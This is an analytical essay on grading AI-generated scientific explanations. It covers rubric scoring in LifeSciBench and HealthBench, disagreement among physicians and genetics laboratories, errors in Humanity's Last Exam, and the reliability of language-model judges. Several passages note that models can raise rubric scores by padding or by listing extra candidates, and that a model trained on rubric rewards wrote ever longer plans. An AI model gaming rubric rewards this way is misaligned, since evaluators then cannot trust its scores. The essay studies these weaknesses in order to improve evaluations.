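The rubric gives extra points for recommending NECTIN4 and HER3 over the other three targets, but no visible line credits the most important explanation, which is why those two are better. For F3, part of that explanation might be that between 80 and 90% of the non-tumour spots express it too, so a drug aimed at F3 might also affect healthy tissue. A model can earn every point for F3 by reporting these numbers without identifying the problem.

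The points also fit poorly with the instructions. Liu and colleagues mention that every target has lines for its measurements, although they print these only for F3, where they are worth 6 points. If the other four targets have the same, the whole rubric adds up to exactly 100, and we can work out what different responses would earn:

- A perfect response that recommends NECTIN4 and HER3 and discusses no other targets would earn 70 points, or 73 if it also mentions checkpoint inhibitors, which the prompt does not ask about. It would barely pass.
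- A perfect response that recommends only NECTIN4, as the prompt allows, would earn at most 53 and fail.
- A response that covers all five targets could earn 100, and no visible line takes points away for ignoring the limit of one or two.

So this rubric has the same weakness as reasoning recall, because listing more candidates can raise the score but never lower it. Some rubrics, including those in OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench, subtract points for bad content. Liu and colleagues write that their criteria can also penalise, but no line in their six sample rubrics does.

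### Rubrics made of reasons

Other samples from LifeSciBench come much closer to grading an explanation. In one, a company wants to treat Alzheimer's disease with an antibody that blocks PILRA, a protein on immune cells. The antibody doesn't recognise the mouse version of the protein, so researchers tested it in mice with transplanted human brain immune cells. The model has to say whether the results are enough to support the treatment.

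The rubric has 11 lines worth 72 points. Concluding that the evidence is insufficient earns 5 points, and the other 67 are for identifying limitations of the experiment. For example, the mice lack a normal immune system outside the brain, where blocking PILRA might increase inflammation. A model that answered "no" without an explanation would score 7%.

This rubric errs in the other direction. A model could list all the limitations, conclude that the evidence is sufficient, and still score 93%. The prompt also includes a question about how strong the evidence is, but the rubric gives no points for identifying strengths, such as the similar effects of removing the gene and blocking the protein. A model that listed every limitation would outscore one that weighed the few most important limitations against the strengths.

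In a task about mapping gene activity in a mouse brain, the rubric gives little credit for reasons. The model gets 4 points for choosing the right method from a list of five, half a point for explaining that densely packed cells have unclear boundaries, and another half point for adding that a weak signal can lead to missed neurons.

A third sample comes closest to preserving an argument. In it, the model reviews a study that averaged readings from pairs of chemical probes. The rubric has one line for knowing that two types of probe give systematically different readings, one for saying that the researchers should have checked each probe's type, and one for the consequence, that averaging across types biases the result. A model that meets all three has given most of the argument, but a grader who marks each line separately never checks whether the model connected them.

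These differences make the results by type of task hard to interpret. GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of the tasks about applying laboratory findings to patients, the category that includes the PILRA question, but only 14.8% of those that required a numerical answer. The model may be better at explaining than at calculating, but it may also be easier to earn 70% of the points for a list of limitations than for an exact result. OpenAI acknowledges that stricter grading could account for part of the gap.

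### Small labels that the model cannot see

A rubric therefore turns an explanation back into many small labels, each recording whether a point was met. One advantage is that a grader only has to look for one point at a time, as with reasoning recall. The result also shows which part of an explanation failed, and a model loses no marks for writing in a different style from the expert.

Unlike the extra fields of a finer label, a rubric also gives the model no hints, because graders apply it after the model has written its explanation. For the TP53 variant with three conflicting laboratory studies, graders could use a rubric to check whether the model mentioned the conflict unprompted.

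A rubric tends to leave out the connection between the facts. Suppose an expert wrote three criteria for the phenylketonuria example: the response must include the figure of 20% of normal activity, the panel's threshold of 50%, and the conclusion that PS3_Supporting applies. A model could meet all three and still give the same wrong reason as before, that the code applies because the patient's blood contained too much phenylalanine.

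The remedy is to make the connection a criterion: "The response says that PS3_Supporting applies *because* 20% is below the threshold." A grader can still answer yes or no, but must read the argument to do so. Because each criterion is supposed to cover a single point, writers tend to list separate facts, but an inference can be a single point too. Whether a rubric grades explanations depends mostly on how many of its criteria test inferences and how many points those criteria are worth.

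A rubric also gives no credit for a good reason its writers didn't think of. In this respect it is no better than comparison with a single curator's text, unless several experts help write it or a grader can add valid points later.

The other obstacle is the amount of work for experts. Writing 25 criteria for each of CGBench's 2,680 examples would mean about 67,000 criteria. ExpertLongBench, a 2025 benchmark of long documents in fields such as law and medicine, offers a compromise that takes less work. Experts write one checklist for each type of task, and a language model fills it in twice, once from the text being graded and once from an expert's reference. The grader then compares the two versions item by item. The checklist stays the same from case to case, but the expected contents are specific to each case, unlike those of the T-FIX lists. The comparison can count both omissions and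 unsupported additions, so neither a very short nor a padded answer has an automatic advantage.

ClinGen's records would suit this method. A checklist for laboratory evidence could include the experiment, the measured result, the threshold, any reason for raising or lowering the evidence's strength, and any conflict with other studies. The curators' notes would supply the expected entries. But the notes are terse, and a curator may have left out a point because it seemed irrelevant or because it seemed too obvious to write down.

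## Do experts agree enough to serve as the standard?

Match rates, reasoning recall and rubrics all grade a model's explanation against what experts wrote. This is sound only if the experts are right, agree with each other and write down their real reasons, and if other valid reasons are rare. If the experts are wrong, a model can lose marks for a correct explanation. If they disagree, its score depends on who wrote the reference. If they leave out reasons, or other good reasons exist, a sound explanation may not match theirs. None of these four conditions holds completely, and most of the evidence is about whether experts agree.

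### How often physicians disagree

In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians read models' replies to health questions and decided whether each reply met a given criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or asking the user for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. They cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

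That may sound low, but the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so luck alone would have produced agreement on 0.77² + 0.23² = 0.646 of the cases. They agreed on 0.775. If we treat every case as having two graders, as 94% of them did, kappa is about

(0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) ≈ 0.36

The physicians in HealthBench graded someone else's text against a given criterion. Physicians writing their own explanations could differ in more ways, but HealthBench has no data on how much those explanations would differ.

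### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model that treats each judgment as the sum of an overall average, the physician's leniency, the difficulty of the criterion, and a remainder. They then calculated how much each part contributes to the variance in the judgments.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
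| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The square root of a variance gives the size of a typical difference, so a typical lenient physician answered "met" about seven percentage points more often than average, and a typical easy criterion raised the rate by about 17 points. Borgohain and Mariathas found seven unusually strict or lenient physicians, but removing their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 points.

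Most, but not all, of the 81.8% of variance tied to individual cases is disagreement. Some replies meet a criterion and others don't, which adds variance even when the physicians agree. If two graders split on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or about 0.11, and almost none of it comes from differences in leniency. The 81.8% corresponds to a variance of 0.148, so about 0.04 is left for differences between replies that the physicians agreed on. Roughly a quarter of the 81.8% therefore reflects these differences, and the rest is disagreement over particular cases.

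It is hard to predict which cases physicians will disagree on. The criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in their judgments, but only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variance in whether they disagree. No medical specialty stood out after correction for multiple comparisons, and a program that used the text of the conversation, the reply and the criterion did no better than chance. Individual physicians may also have been inconsistent. Nobody in HealthBench judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

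One thing did make a clear difference. A separate group process among physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect (it multiplied the odds by 1.01), although the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 25%. A possible explanation for this surprising result is that physicians can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should say so. Geneticists could likewise agree that the three laboratory studies of the TP53 variant conflict.

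### What this means for improving tests

Supplying missing context could reduce disagreement among physicians by more than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They stress that the tags explain only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, so most of it would remain whatever test designers did about context. But physicians split about 19% of the time across the tagged cases. If supplying the missing context brought the worst group down to 13%, the overall rate would also fall to about 13%, which would remove nearly a third of the splits.

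That reading is optimistic, because nobody tested it by rewriting the conversations. Conversations that lack context may also come with harder criteria. Physicians disagreed most often, in 30% of cases, about whether a reply included a request for the information needed.

Still, the data suggest that it would help to give everyone who writes or grades an explanation the same information. In clinical genetics, this means the paper with its tables and supplements, the panel's rules, and whatever the panel already knew about the variant. Choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would achieve little, and so would rewriting the criteria alone.

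### How often geneticists disagree

Geneticists have tested agreement on labels by giving several laboratories the same variants. In the best-known comparison, published by Amendola and colleagues in 2016, nine laboratories from a US research consortium all classified the same nine variants, and three laboratories classified each of another 90. Caleshu and Ashley (2016) recount in *Taming the genome* that the laboratories agreed on the class of only 34% of the variants when they used their own methods, and that the new 2015 guideline did not improve agreement. Discussion raised agreement to 71%, and the laboratories still disagreed in a way likely to affect a patient's care on only 5% of the variants.

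Caleshu and Ashley suspect that the laboratories may have picked difficult variants. In ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' classifications, laboratories differed on 17% of nearly 13,000 variants. Later comparisons also started with agreement above 34%. In *BRCA1 Norway*, hospital laboratories compared their classifications of 126 variants in a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer.

| Comparison | At first | After reassessment | After discussion |
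|---|---|---|---|
| Nine US laboratories, 99 variants | 34% | – | 71% |
| Norwegian hospitals, 126 variants | 70% | 86% | 90% |

*A methodological framework for real-world performance studies of clinical variant classification platforms* reports full agreement rates of 54 to 76% in studies with several laboratories.

Much of the disagreement came from differences in information, as in HealthBench. *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reviews a 2017 study of 242 variants that laboratories had classified differently. For 112 of the variants, the laboratories agreed after one repeated its analysis with current data. Sharing unpublished data could settle about 70 more.

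The harder disagreements were over how to apply the codes. In the 2016 comparison, laboratories differed at least once on 27 of the guideline's 28 criteria. The study's *Erratum* lists PS3 among the codes whose strength the laboratories most often changed. In a survey cited by *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, only 36% of laboratories used the criteria exactly as written. Gene-specific rules help. Laboratories in a US research programme resolved 54 differences that affected what they would report to participants, and ClinGen's gene-specific rules helped resolve 18 of them (*Harmonizing variant classification for return of results in the All of Us*).

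ClinGen's panels have the detailed rules, shared data and habit of discussion that the laboratories lacked in 2016, so their codes should be a more reliable standard than a single laboratory's. The notes beside the codes may be less reliable, since a panel can agree on a code without every member checking how the curator worded the reason. Discussion can also lead a group to the same mistake, and Caleshu and Ashley warn that laboratories should aim to be correct as well as to agree.

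### Errors in what experts write

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a good place to look for expert errors because contributors had to submit an answer and a written solution with each of its 2,500 questions. Reviewers did not check all of the solutions thoroughly, because Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

The organisers later had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions, and discussed each suspected error with the student and the question's author. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. For a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question. It would have been 25% if a single objection had been enough to count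 as disagreement, so some of the objections were mistaken. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer using an old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole collection, judging each question, answer and solution separately. They accepted 668 items unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the items they did not accept at first, solutions were invalid more often than answers. In biology and medicine, 38.2% of the answers and 66.4% of the solutions were invalid, compared with 36.8% and 65.9% in mathematics.

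These rates are probably much higher than those for ordinary expert writing. The organisers only kept questions that leading models had failed, which favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. ClinGen's records did not go through such a filter. Models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the corrected questions and answers, but this is weak evidence that the corrections are right, because Zhai's team had used models to suggest some of them.

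### How a written reason exposes a wrong label

One of the corrected questions was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts when the same model is used as both draft and target. The answer in the key was less than 100% of the time.

Someone with only the key would know that it differed from their own answer, but not why. The written solution gave the reason, which was that computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. This is a fact about hardware. In the method itself, the chance of acceptance is

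min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the proposed text. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1 and the target always accepts. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer accordingly. The solution also shows that the contributor had a coherent point in mind, and an engineer might defend "less than 100%" as a description of what happens in practice.

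Written evidence has exposed wrong labels in genetics too. In *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis*, Chinese laboratories classified the same seven variants and listed the codes behind each classification. In 11 of 335 assessments (3.3%), the codes did not add up to the class the laboratory chose, an error a reader could find without knowing the right answer. Australian laboratories share their evidence in a common format on a platform called Shariant. They settled differences in an average of 17 days by comparing this evidence, even without discussion (*Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Critically Ill Infants and Children*).

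So an expert's explanation may contain more errors than the label beside it, but it also helps other people to find errors in both.

### What experts leave out

Curators and doctors write brief explanations for colleagues, which affects the scores of models compared with them. A model that gives the panel's threshold along with the 20% figure has explained more to an outsider, but it scores no higher if the curator didn't mention the threshold. A worse problem for the test is that a model can miss a decisive point and still match a reference that leaves it out.

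Experts also often write their reasons after they have decided. A geneticist may suspect that a variant is harmful because it resembles others they have seen in years of practice, then look for evidence that the rules accept and record only that evidence. Someone writing a case report already knows the final diagnosis and can choose the clues that turned out to matter. In both cases, the written reasons could support the decision well but poorly reflect how the expert reached it.

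This is a problem for anyone who wants to compare how models and experts think, but it matters less for grading explanations. A reference explanation doesn't have to show how the curator actually reached the code, as long as the reasons it gives are true and sufficient to support that code. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that experts write down their real reasons.

There seems to be no count of how often curators' notes or case reports fail even this weaker test. The closest evidence is from Zhai and colleagues, who report that missing information was the most common defect in the biology and medicine solutions they revised, at 45% of defects. However, they refer to this defect by number, and in their list of solution defects that number stands for steps that contradict established facts, so we can't tell which of the two was the most common.

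### Are other valid reasons rare?

When experts can choose their evidence, they often give different valid reasons. Lin and colleagues describe three laboratories that cited different publications to support their classifications of the same variant. *A methodological framework* compared results for 184 variants and found seven outright conflicts, and both sides were defensible in all seven.

CGBench leaves less room for alternatives because the model and the curator work from the same paper and the judge only compares explanations for the same code. A paper with one experiment on the variant will usually give one good reason for PS3, but a paper with three may give several, and CGBench can't credit the ones the curator left out. A diagnosis leaves even more room, since a patient's history can contain a dozen facts that point to the same disease.

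### Using more than one expert

An evaluator could collect several reference explanations for each case and accept a model's explanation if it matches any of them. This would credit more valid reasons, but a lenient judge model would undo much of the benefit. CGBench's judge rejected only 45% of mismatches. If its errors were independent, it would reject a bad explanation against all three of three references only 0.45³ ≈ 9% of the time. Evaluators who add references therefore need a stricter judge.

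They could also ask a panel to grade each case and take the average. The Spearman–Brown formula, which earlier gave the reliability of a longer exam, works for extra graders too. If we take the kappa of 0.36 from HealthBench as the reliability of one physician, three physicians would reach

3 × 0.36 / (1 + 2 × 0.36) ≈ 0.63

and it would take about seven to reach 0.80. For HealthBench's 29,511 cases, that means over 200,000 judgments, more than three times as many as OpenAI collected. The calculation also assumes that physicians differ because each makes independent errors. If they hold settled but different views of what a good reply is, a larger panel will measure the division more precisely without removing it.

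When experts disagree, it makes sense to record the disagreement. A single reference answer can't distinguish a model whose answer matches that of two physicians out of five from one whose answer matches none. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports results separately for items on which human raters were unanimous and items on which they split. It also scores each rater against the average of the others, to show how well a person does at the same task. For one set of essays by language learners, a rater gave the same level as the others' rounded average only 51.4% of the time. An automated grader that agreed with the raters half the time on those essays would do about as well as a person.

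Some evaluators would prefer to score only the points on which experts agree. In HealthBench, this would keep 77.5% of the cases. It would not have to exclude open medical questions, since physicians agreed on those about as often as on settled ones. But agreement between two physicians is weak evidence of a consensus. If half of all physicians would accept a reply, two picked at random would still agree half the time. The remaining cases would also tend to be the clearly good and clearly bad replies, which make it harder to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

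### Are labels any better?

Labels come from the same experts, so these objections apply to them too. The low agreement among the nine laboratories in 2016 was on labels. Borgohain and Mariathas cite similar results from other fields. Pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline cases, and when psychiatrists tested the official criteria for major depression, their agreement had a kappa of 0.28. All of this disagreement also affects a benchmark that grades only labels, but its scores don't show it.

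Explanations are less reliable than labels in some respects. They contain several claims, any of which can be wrong, and benchmark designers have checked them less carefully because they don't affect the usual scores. Consistent with this, Zhai's team found a higher error rate in solutions. An evaluator who wants to grade against existing explanations should expect to pay for a review of them first.

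In other respects, explanations may be a more reliable standard than labels. Suppose two curators read the 1998 paper on the PAH enzyme, and one chooses PS3 while the other chooses PS3_Supporting. Their labels conflict because they disagree about how much the finding should count, but both would probably write that the enzyme kept about 20% of its activity. A grader who scored the finding and the inference separately could hold models to the finding, which the experts agree on, and treat the strength of the evidence as disputed.

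Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. A simple test would be to give a second curator the same papers and codes as in CGBench, have them write their own reasons, and compare the two curators' notes in the same way as a model's. GPT-4o's best match rate was 70% before any correction for the judge's errors. If two curators matched each other 95% of the time, the model would be well below expert agreement, but if they matched only 70% of the time, its score would reflect the variety of good reasons more than the model's ability.

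## How reliably can a language model mark free text?

Experts are too slow and expensive to mark thousands of explanations against a reference or rubric, so evaluators automate the marking. Older programs compare an explanation's wording or general meaning with that of a reference. Most current benchmarks use a judge model, which is a language model that marks each explanation using a reference explanation or a rubric. On narrow questions, some judge models agree with an expert about as often as a second expert does. They do much worse when they have to determine on their own whether a claim is true or an argument is good.

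### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, two measures from the early 2000s, score a text by the words it shares with a reference. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If both texts have the same length, the score is the length of that series divided by the length of either text.

Suppose the reference is "The altered enzyme had 20% of normal activity", which has eight words:

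| Model's explanation | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The altered enzyme had 90% of normal activity | 7 | 0.88 | No |
| Mutant protein kept a fifth of its function | 1 | 0.13 | Yes |

The wrong explanation scores seven times as high as the right one, even though activity of 90% would be evidence that the variant is benign. The program treats "20%" as one of eight words.

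Embeddings solve part of this problem. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar uses of language get similar lists. A program usually compares two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common. The second explanation should now do better, because "a fifth of its function" means nearly the same as "20% of normal activity". But the first will probably still score well, since it describes the same enzyme and measurement. "PS3 applies" and "PS3 does not apply" are also very similar by this measure. An evaluator can set a minimum similarity, but one low enough to accept correct paraphrases will often also accept a changed number or a missing "not".

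*M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared word overlap, a judge model and experts as ways of marking explanations. Models had to decide whether a figure and its caption supported a scientific claim, and explain why. DeepSeek-3.2 judged the explanations, and 20 experts rated 240 of them for how true they were to the evidence, without knowing which model had written each one. The overlap and judge scores in the table are for the medical claims, while the experts' ratings cover all fields.

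| Model | ROUGE-L (%) | Judge's score for correctness (1–10) | Experts' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 33.0 | 7.83 | 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.8 | 7.19 | 3.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30.2 | 9.43 | 3.54 |

GPT-5-mini ranked last of the three models on word overlap, but both the judge and the experts ranked it first. But the experts saw much less difference between the models than the judge did, and a gap of 0.13 on a five-point scale could easily be chance with about 80 explanations per model. The reference explanations were written by a language model, and experts accepted 85% of the medical ones and 73% of the others. A high overlap score may therefore partly reflect a writing style similar to that model's.

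### A judge with the answer in hand

A judge model can recognise that "a fifth" means 20% and that 90% does not. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested how much a judge needs to be told, using research into perovskites, crystals used in a newer kind of solar cell. They wrote 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type of cell is, and computed the answers from 45,441 records of real devices. Six systems, all using the model Qwen3-14B, answered every question. Five looked up information in different ways, and one had no access to any sources. Of the 4,530 answers, only 20.4% were right.

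The judges marked each answer under three conditions: with the computed answer (the key), with the passages and database results the system had used, and with only the question and the answer.

| Judge | Extra information | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
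| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

Opus made almost no mistakes when it had the answer key. Without the key, it rejected almost a third of the right answers, and the retrieved passages barely helped. Eight passages aren't enough to confirm a median that depends on hundreds of papers. But Opus also struggled with questions about a single paper, accepting 30% of the wrong answers even when it had the passages. A paper on solar cells reports many devices, including controls and early versions, and a model can easily quote a real figure for the wrong device. It can make the same kind of mistake with a genetics paper that reports several experiments on the same variant.

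These errors can cancel out in the total. With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers as right, and the true figure was 20.4%. The errors of the two smaller judges, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did not cancel out. Without a key, both gave first place to the system with no sources, which was right only 4.2% of the time.

A judge with an answer key mainly has to find a value in a few sentences and compare it with the one in the key. Success at this task is good evidence that a strong judge could check whether an explanation reports 20% enzyme activity, but weaker evidence that it could tell whether two arguments are the same. CGBench's judge also had a reference, but it caught fewer than half of the mismatches in a small check, though it was an older model.

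### A judge with a rubric

Three studies from 2025 compared judges with people on longer texts, and a fourth, from 2026, used short answers.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions in law and finance. Two experts and three judge models then decided whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the questions met each criterion. The best judge model's agreement with the two experts averaged a kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589 between the experts.

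*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 303 reports from three AI agents that search the web and write up what they find. Nine annotators and three judge models marked the reports against rubrics. The rubric writers had strong technical backgrounds but were not necessarily specialists in the topic. The study measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

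In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. For each of 100 machine learning research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. Judge models made the same comparison and also marked the plans against rubrics.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark students' short answers to science questions using a reference answer and marking guidelines.

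| Study | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Criterion met or not | 0.54–0.61 | Kappa |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Criterion met or not | 0.77–0.80 | Macro F1 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Criterion met or not | 0.72–0.76 | Macro F1 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Criterion met, partly met or not met | 0.53–0.57 | Macro F1 |
| Deng and colleagues | Answer right or wrong | 0.51 | Kappa |
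| Deng and colleagues | One of five categories | 0.34 | Kappa |
| Goel and colleagues | Which plan is better overall | 0.08–0.44 | Kappa |
| Goel and colleagues | Rubric item satisfied or not | 0.10–0.25 | Kappa |

Partial credit lowers agreement, but by less than the macro F1 scores suggest. If all grades are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three, so some of the drop comes from having a third grade. Kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell in the study of students' answers. The judge in that study often confused "correct" with "partially correct", which people also find hard to tell apart.

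### Why the results differ so much

The PRBench criteria are deliberately easy to mark. Each one, like those in LifeSciBench, covers a single point that a grader can check from the response alone, and most readers should agree on whether the response meets it. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) depends on the same property, because its judge sees only the response and one criterion, not the original task. To choose the better of two research plans, by contrast, a judge has to weigh rigour against feasibility and guess how the research would turn out.

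The experts found that hard too. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons, but all three agreed for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had picked the trained model's plan at random 70% of the time, all three would have agreed for

0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37

or 37% of the goals. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, but the experts seem to have agreed about the trend more than about particular plans. A judge could hardly match their majority verdict well when the majority was often two against one.

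GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the majority about equally often (75% and 74%), but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can be high when a judge simply favours the trained model. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed half the time, for a kappa of 0.08. The margins of error are about 0.2 either way, so the order of the three judges is uncertain.

The low agreement on rubric items has another cause. A judge could mark an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general rules, which required, for instance, a specific solution, a good justification and no overlooked flaws. The experts applied the same rubric less strictly, tending to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all. GPT-5 agreed with 95% of the experts' "not satisfied" verdicts on the trained model's plans, but with only 29% of their "satisfied" verdicts. Before blaming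 the judge for this kind of gap, an evaluator should have both sides mark a few examples and compare their reasons.

Goel and colleagues also measured the judges' agreement on each general rule. Kappa was about 0.6 for whether a plan covered everything in the item, but below 0.35 for whether its rationale was well justified. The low agreement on justification is a problem for grading explanations, because the quality of the justification is what an evaluator wants to know. Criteria that state a specific inference, like the one for PS3_Supporting, avoid part of this problem.

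The wording of the criteria also affects how well a model marks. In Sharma and colleagues' study, adding short examples to the criteria raised macro F1 by one to three points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to what guessing would score. The rewriting probably changed what the criteria meant.

A language model judge can mislabel a response on a negative criterion even when it interprets the response correctly. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's explanation correctly said that the response should fail, but its label marked the criterion as met.

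### Consistency, consensus and agreement with experts

A language model judge can give the same verdict twice, or agree with a second judge, and still disagree with experts. Papers often present either result as evidence that the judge is reliable.

In the perovskite study, Opus marked 300 answers a second time without the key and gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them, yet it rejected nearly a third of the right answers. A judge that makes a systematic error will repeat it, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Inconsistent verdicts can be a warning sign, though. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each student answer and kept only the marks on which the runs largely agreed. With two grades, raising the required agreement from 55% to 95% increased accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1%, which still left about one in five of the remaining marks wrong.

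*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to grade 1,850 attempts at physics experiments. A second judge checked 207 of them and largely agreed, and the top and bottom of the ranking stayed the same. This agreement makes it less likely that the results depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still share a blind spot.

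Han and Kim measured all three properties in one experiment. Five judge models scored news summaries that experts had already rated. The researchers found the parts of the rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them more clearly, without showing it the experts' ratings. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two graders. They compared the judges with the experts using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same texts.

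| What they measured | Original rubric | Clarified rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 changes its score between runs | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna changes its score between runs | 24.6% | 21.4% |
| Agreement among the five judges (alpha) | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Agreement between the judges and experts (tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 |

The clearer rubric brought the judges closer to each other but not to the experts, and it made Opus slightly less consistent with itself. Suppose a rubric asks whether an explanation "addresses the strength of the evidence". Some judges may accept the word "supporting", while others require a reason for that level. If an editor adds that naming the level is enough, the judges will all agree, but on the wrong reading if the experts wanted a reason.

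As a control, Han and Kim had the same editor rewrite an equal number of other clauses. Agreement among the judges hardly changed (0.572). Agreement with the experts was slightly higher than under either of the other rubrics (0.516), though the difference could be chance. Clarifying the rubrics had a clear effect on consensus for the news summaries, but not for HealthBench or a set of dialogues. Han and Kim therefore advise using disagreement between judges to find unclear clauses, but having experts decide what those clauses mean.

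The judges in a panel may not be very independent either. Three of the five were Claude models, and on the news summaries they agreed with each other more (average kappa 0.71) than three small models from different companies did (0.58). The Claude models were also larger on average, so their size may explain the difference. But if models from one family make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them adds less information than a vote among the same number of independent judges.

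### Length, order and familiar style

A judge can also give texts higher scores for reasons unrelated to their quality. Length is hard to separate from quality, as it was with reasoning recall. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the length of the reports correlated with their scores at about 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the three agents, which accounts for only 6 to 8% of the variation in scores. Isolating a length bias would require making the reports longer without adding information.

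Training on rubric scores greatly strengthens a model's incentive to write more. When Goel and colleagues first rewarded a model for satisfying rubric items, its plans grew much longer. They then limited each plan to 750 words and penalised any that went over. Longer answers do not always score higher, however. In PRBench, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly twice as much as the highest-scoring models. PRBench's rubrics can subtract up to ten points for a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code, so padding can lower a score.

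When a language model compares two texts, their order can affect its verdict. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. When the verdict changed, it usually favoured whichever answer came first. Newer models may do better, but running both orders, as CGBench's team did, is an easy precaution. The problem doesn't arise when a model marks a single explanation against one criterion.

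A judge may also prefer texts that resemble its own. GPT-5 wrote the highest-scoring research plans in Goel and colleagues' automated tests, and it was also one of the three judges. The pattern of results stayed the same without its marks, so self-preference had little effect there. The perovskite study gives more reason for concern. Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, and when it judged them without an answer key, it accepted 68% of the wrong ones it had written from memory. Qwen3-8B, from the same family, accepted 91%. A judge that has learned the same errors as the writer can't be expected to notice them. But these models may simply be lenient towards any confident answer, and the study can't rule this out because it had no answers by other models.

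### Changing the judge can change the winner

Goel and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three fields, then asked three judges whether they preferred its plans to the original model's. The table shows how often each judge chose the trained model's plan.

| Field | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 51.8% | 80.0% | 70.0% |
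| Preprints in eight quantitative subjects | 55.9% | 29.3% | 64.8% | – |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 28.5% | 69.1% | – |

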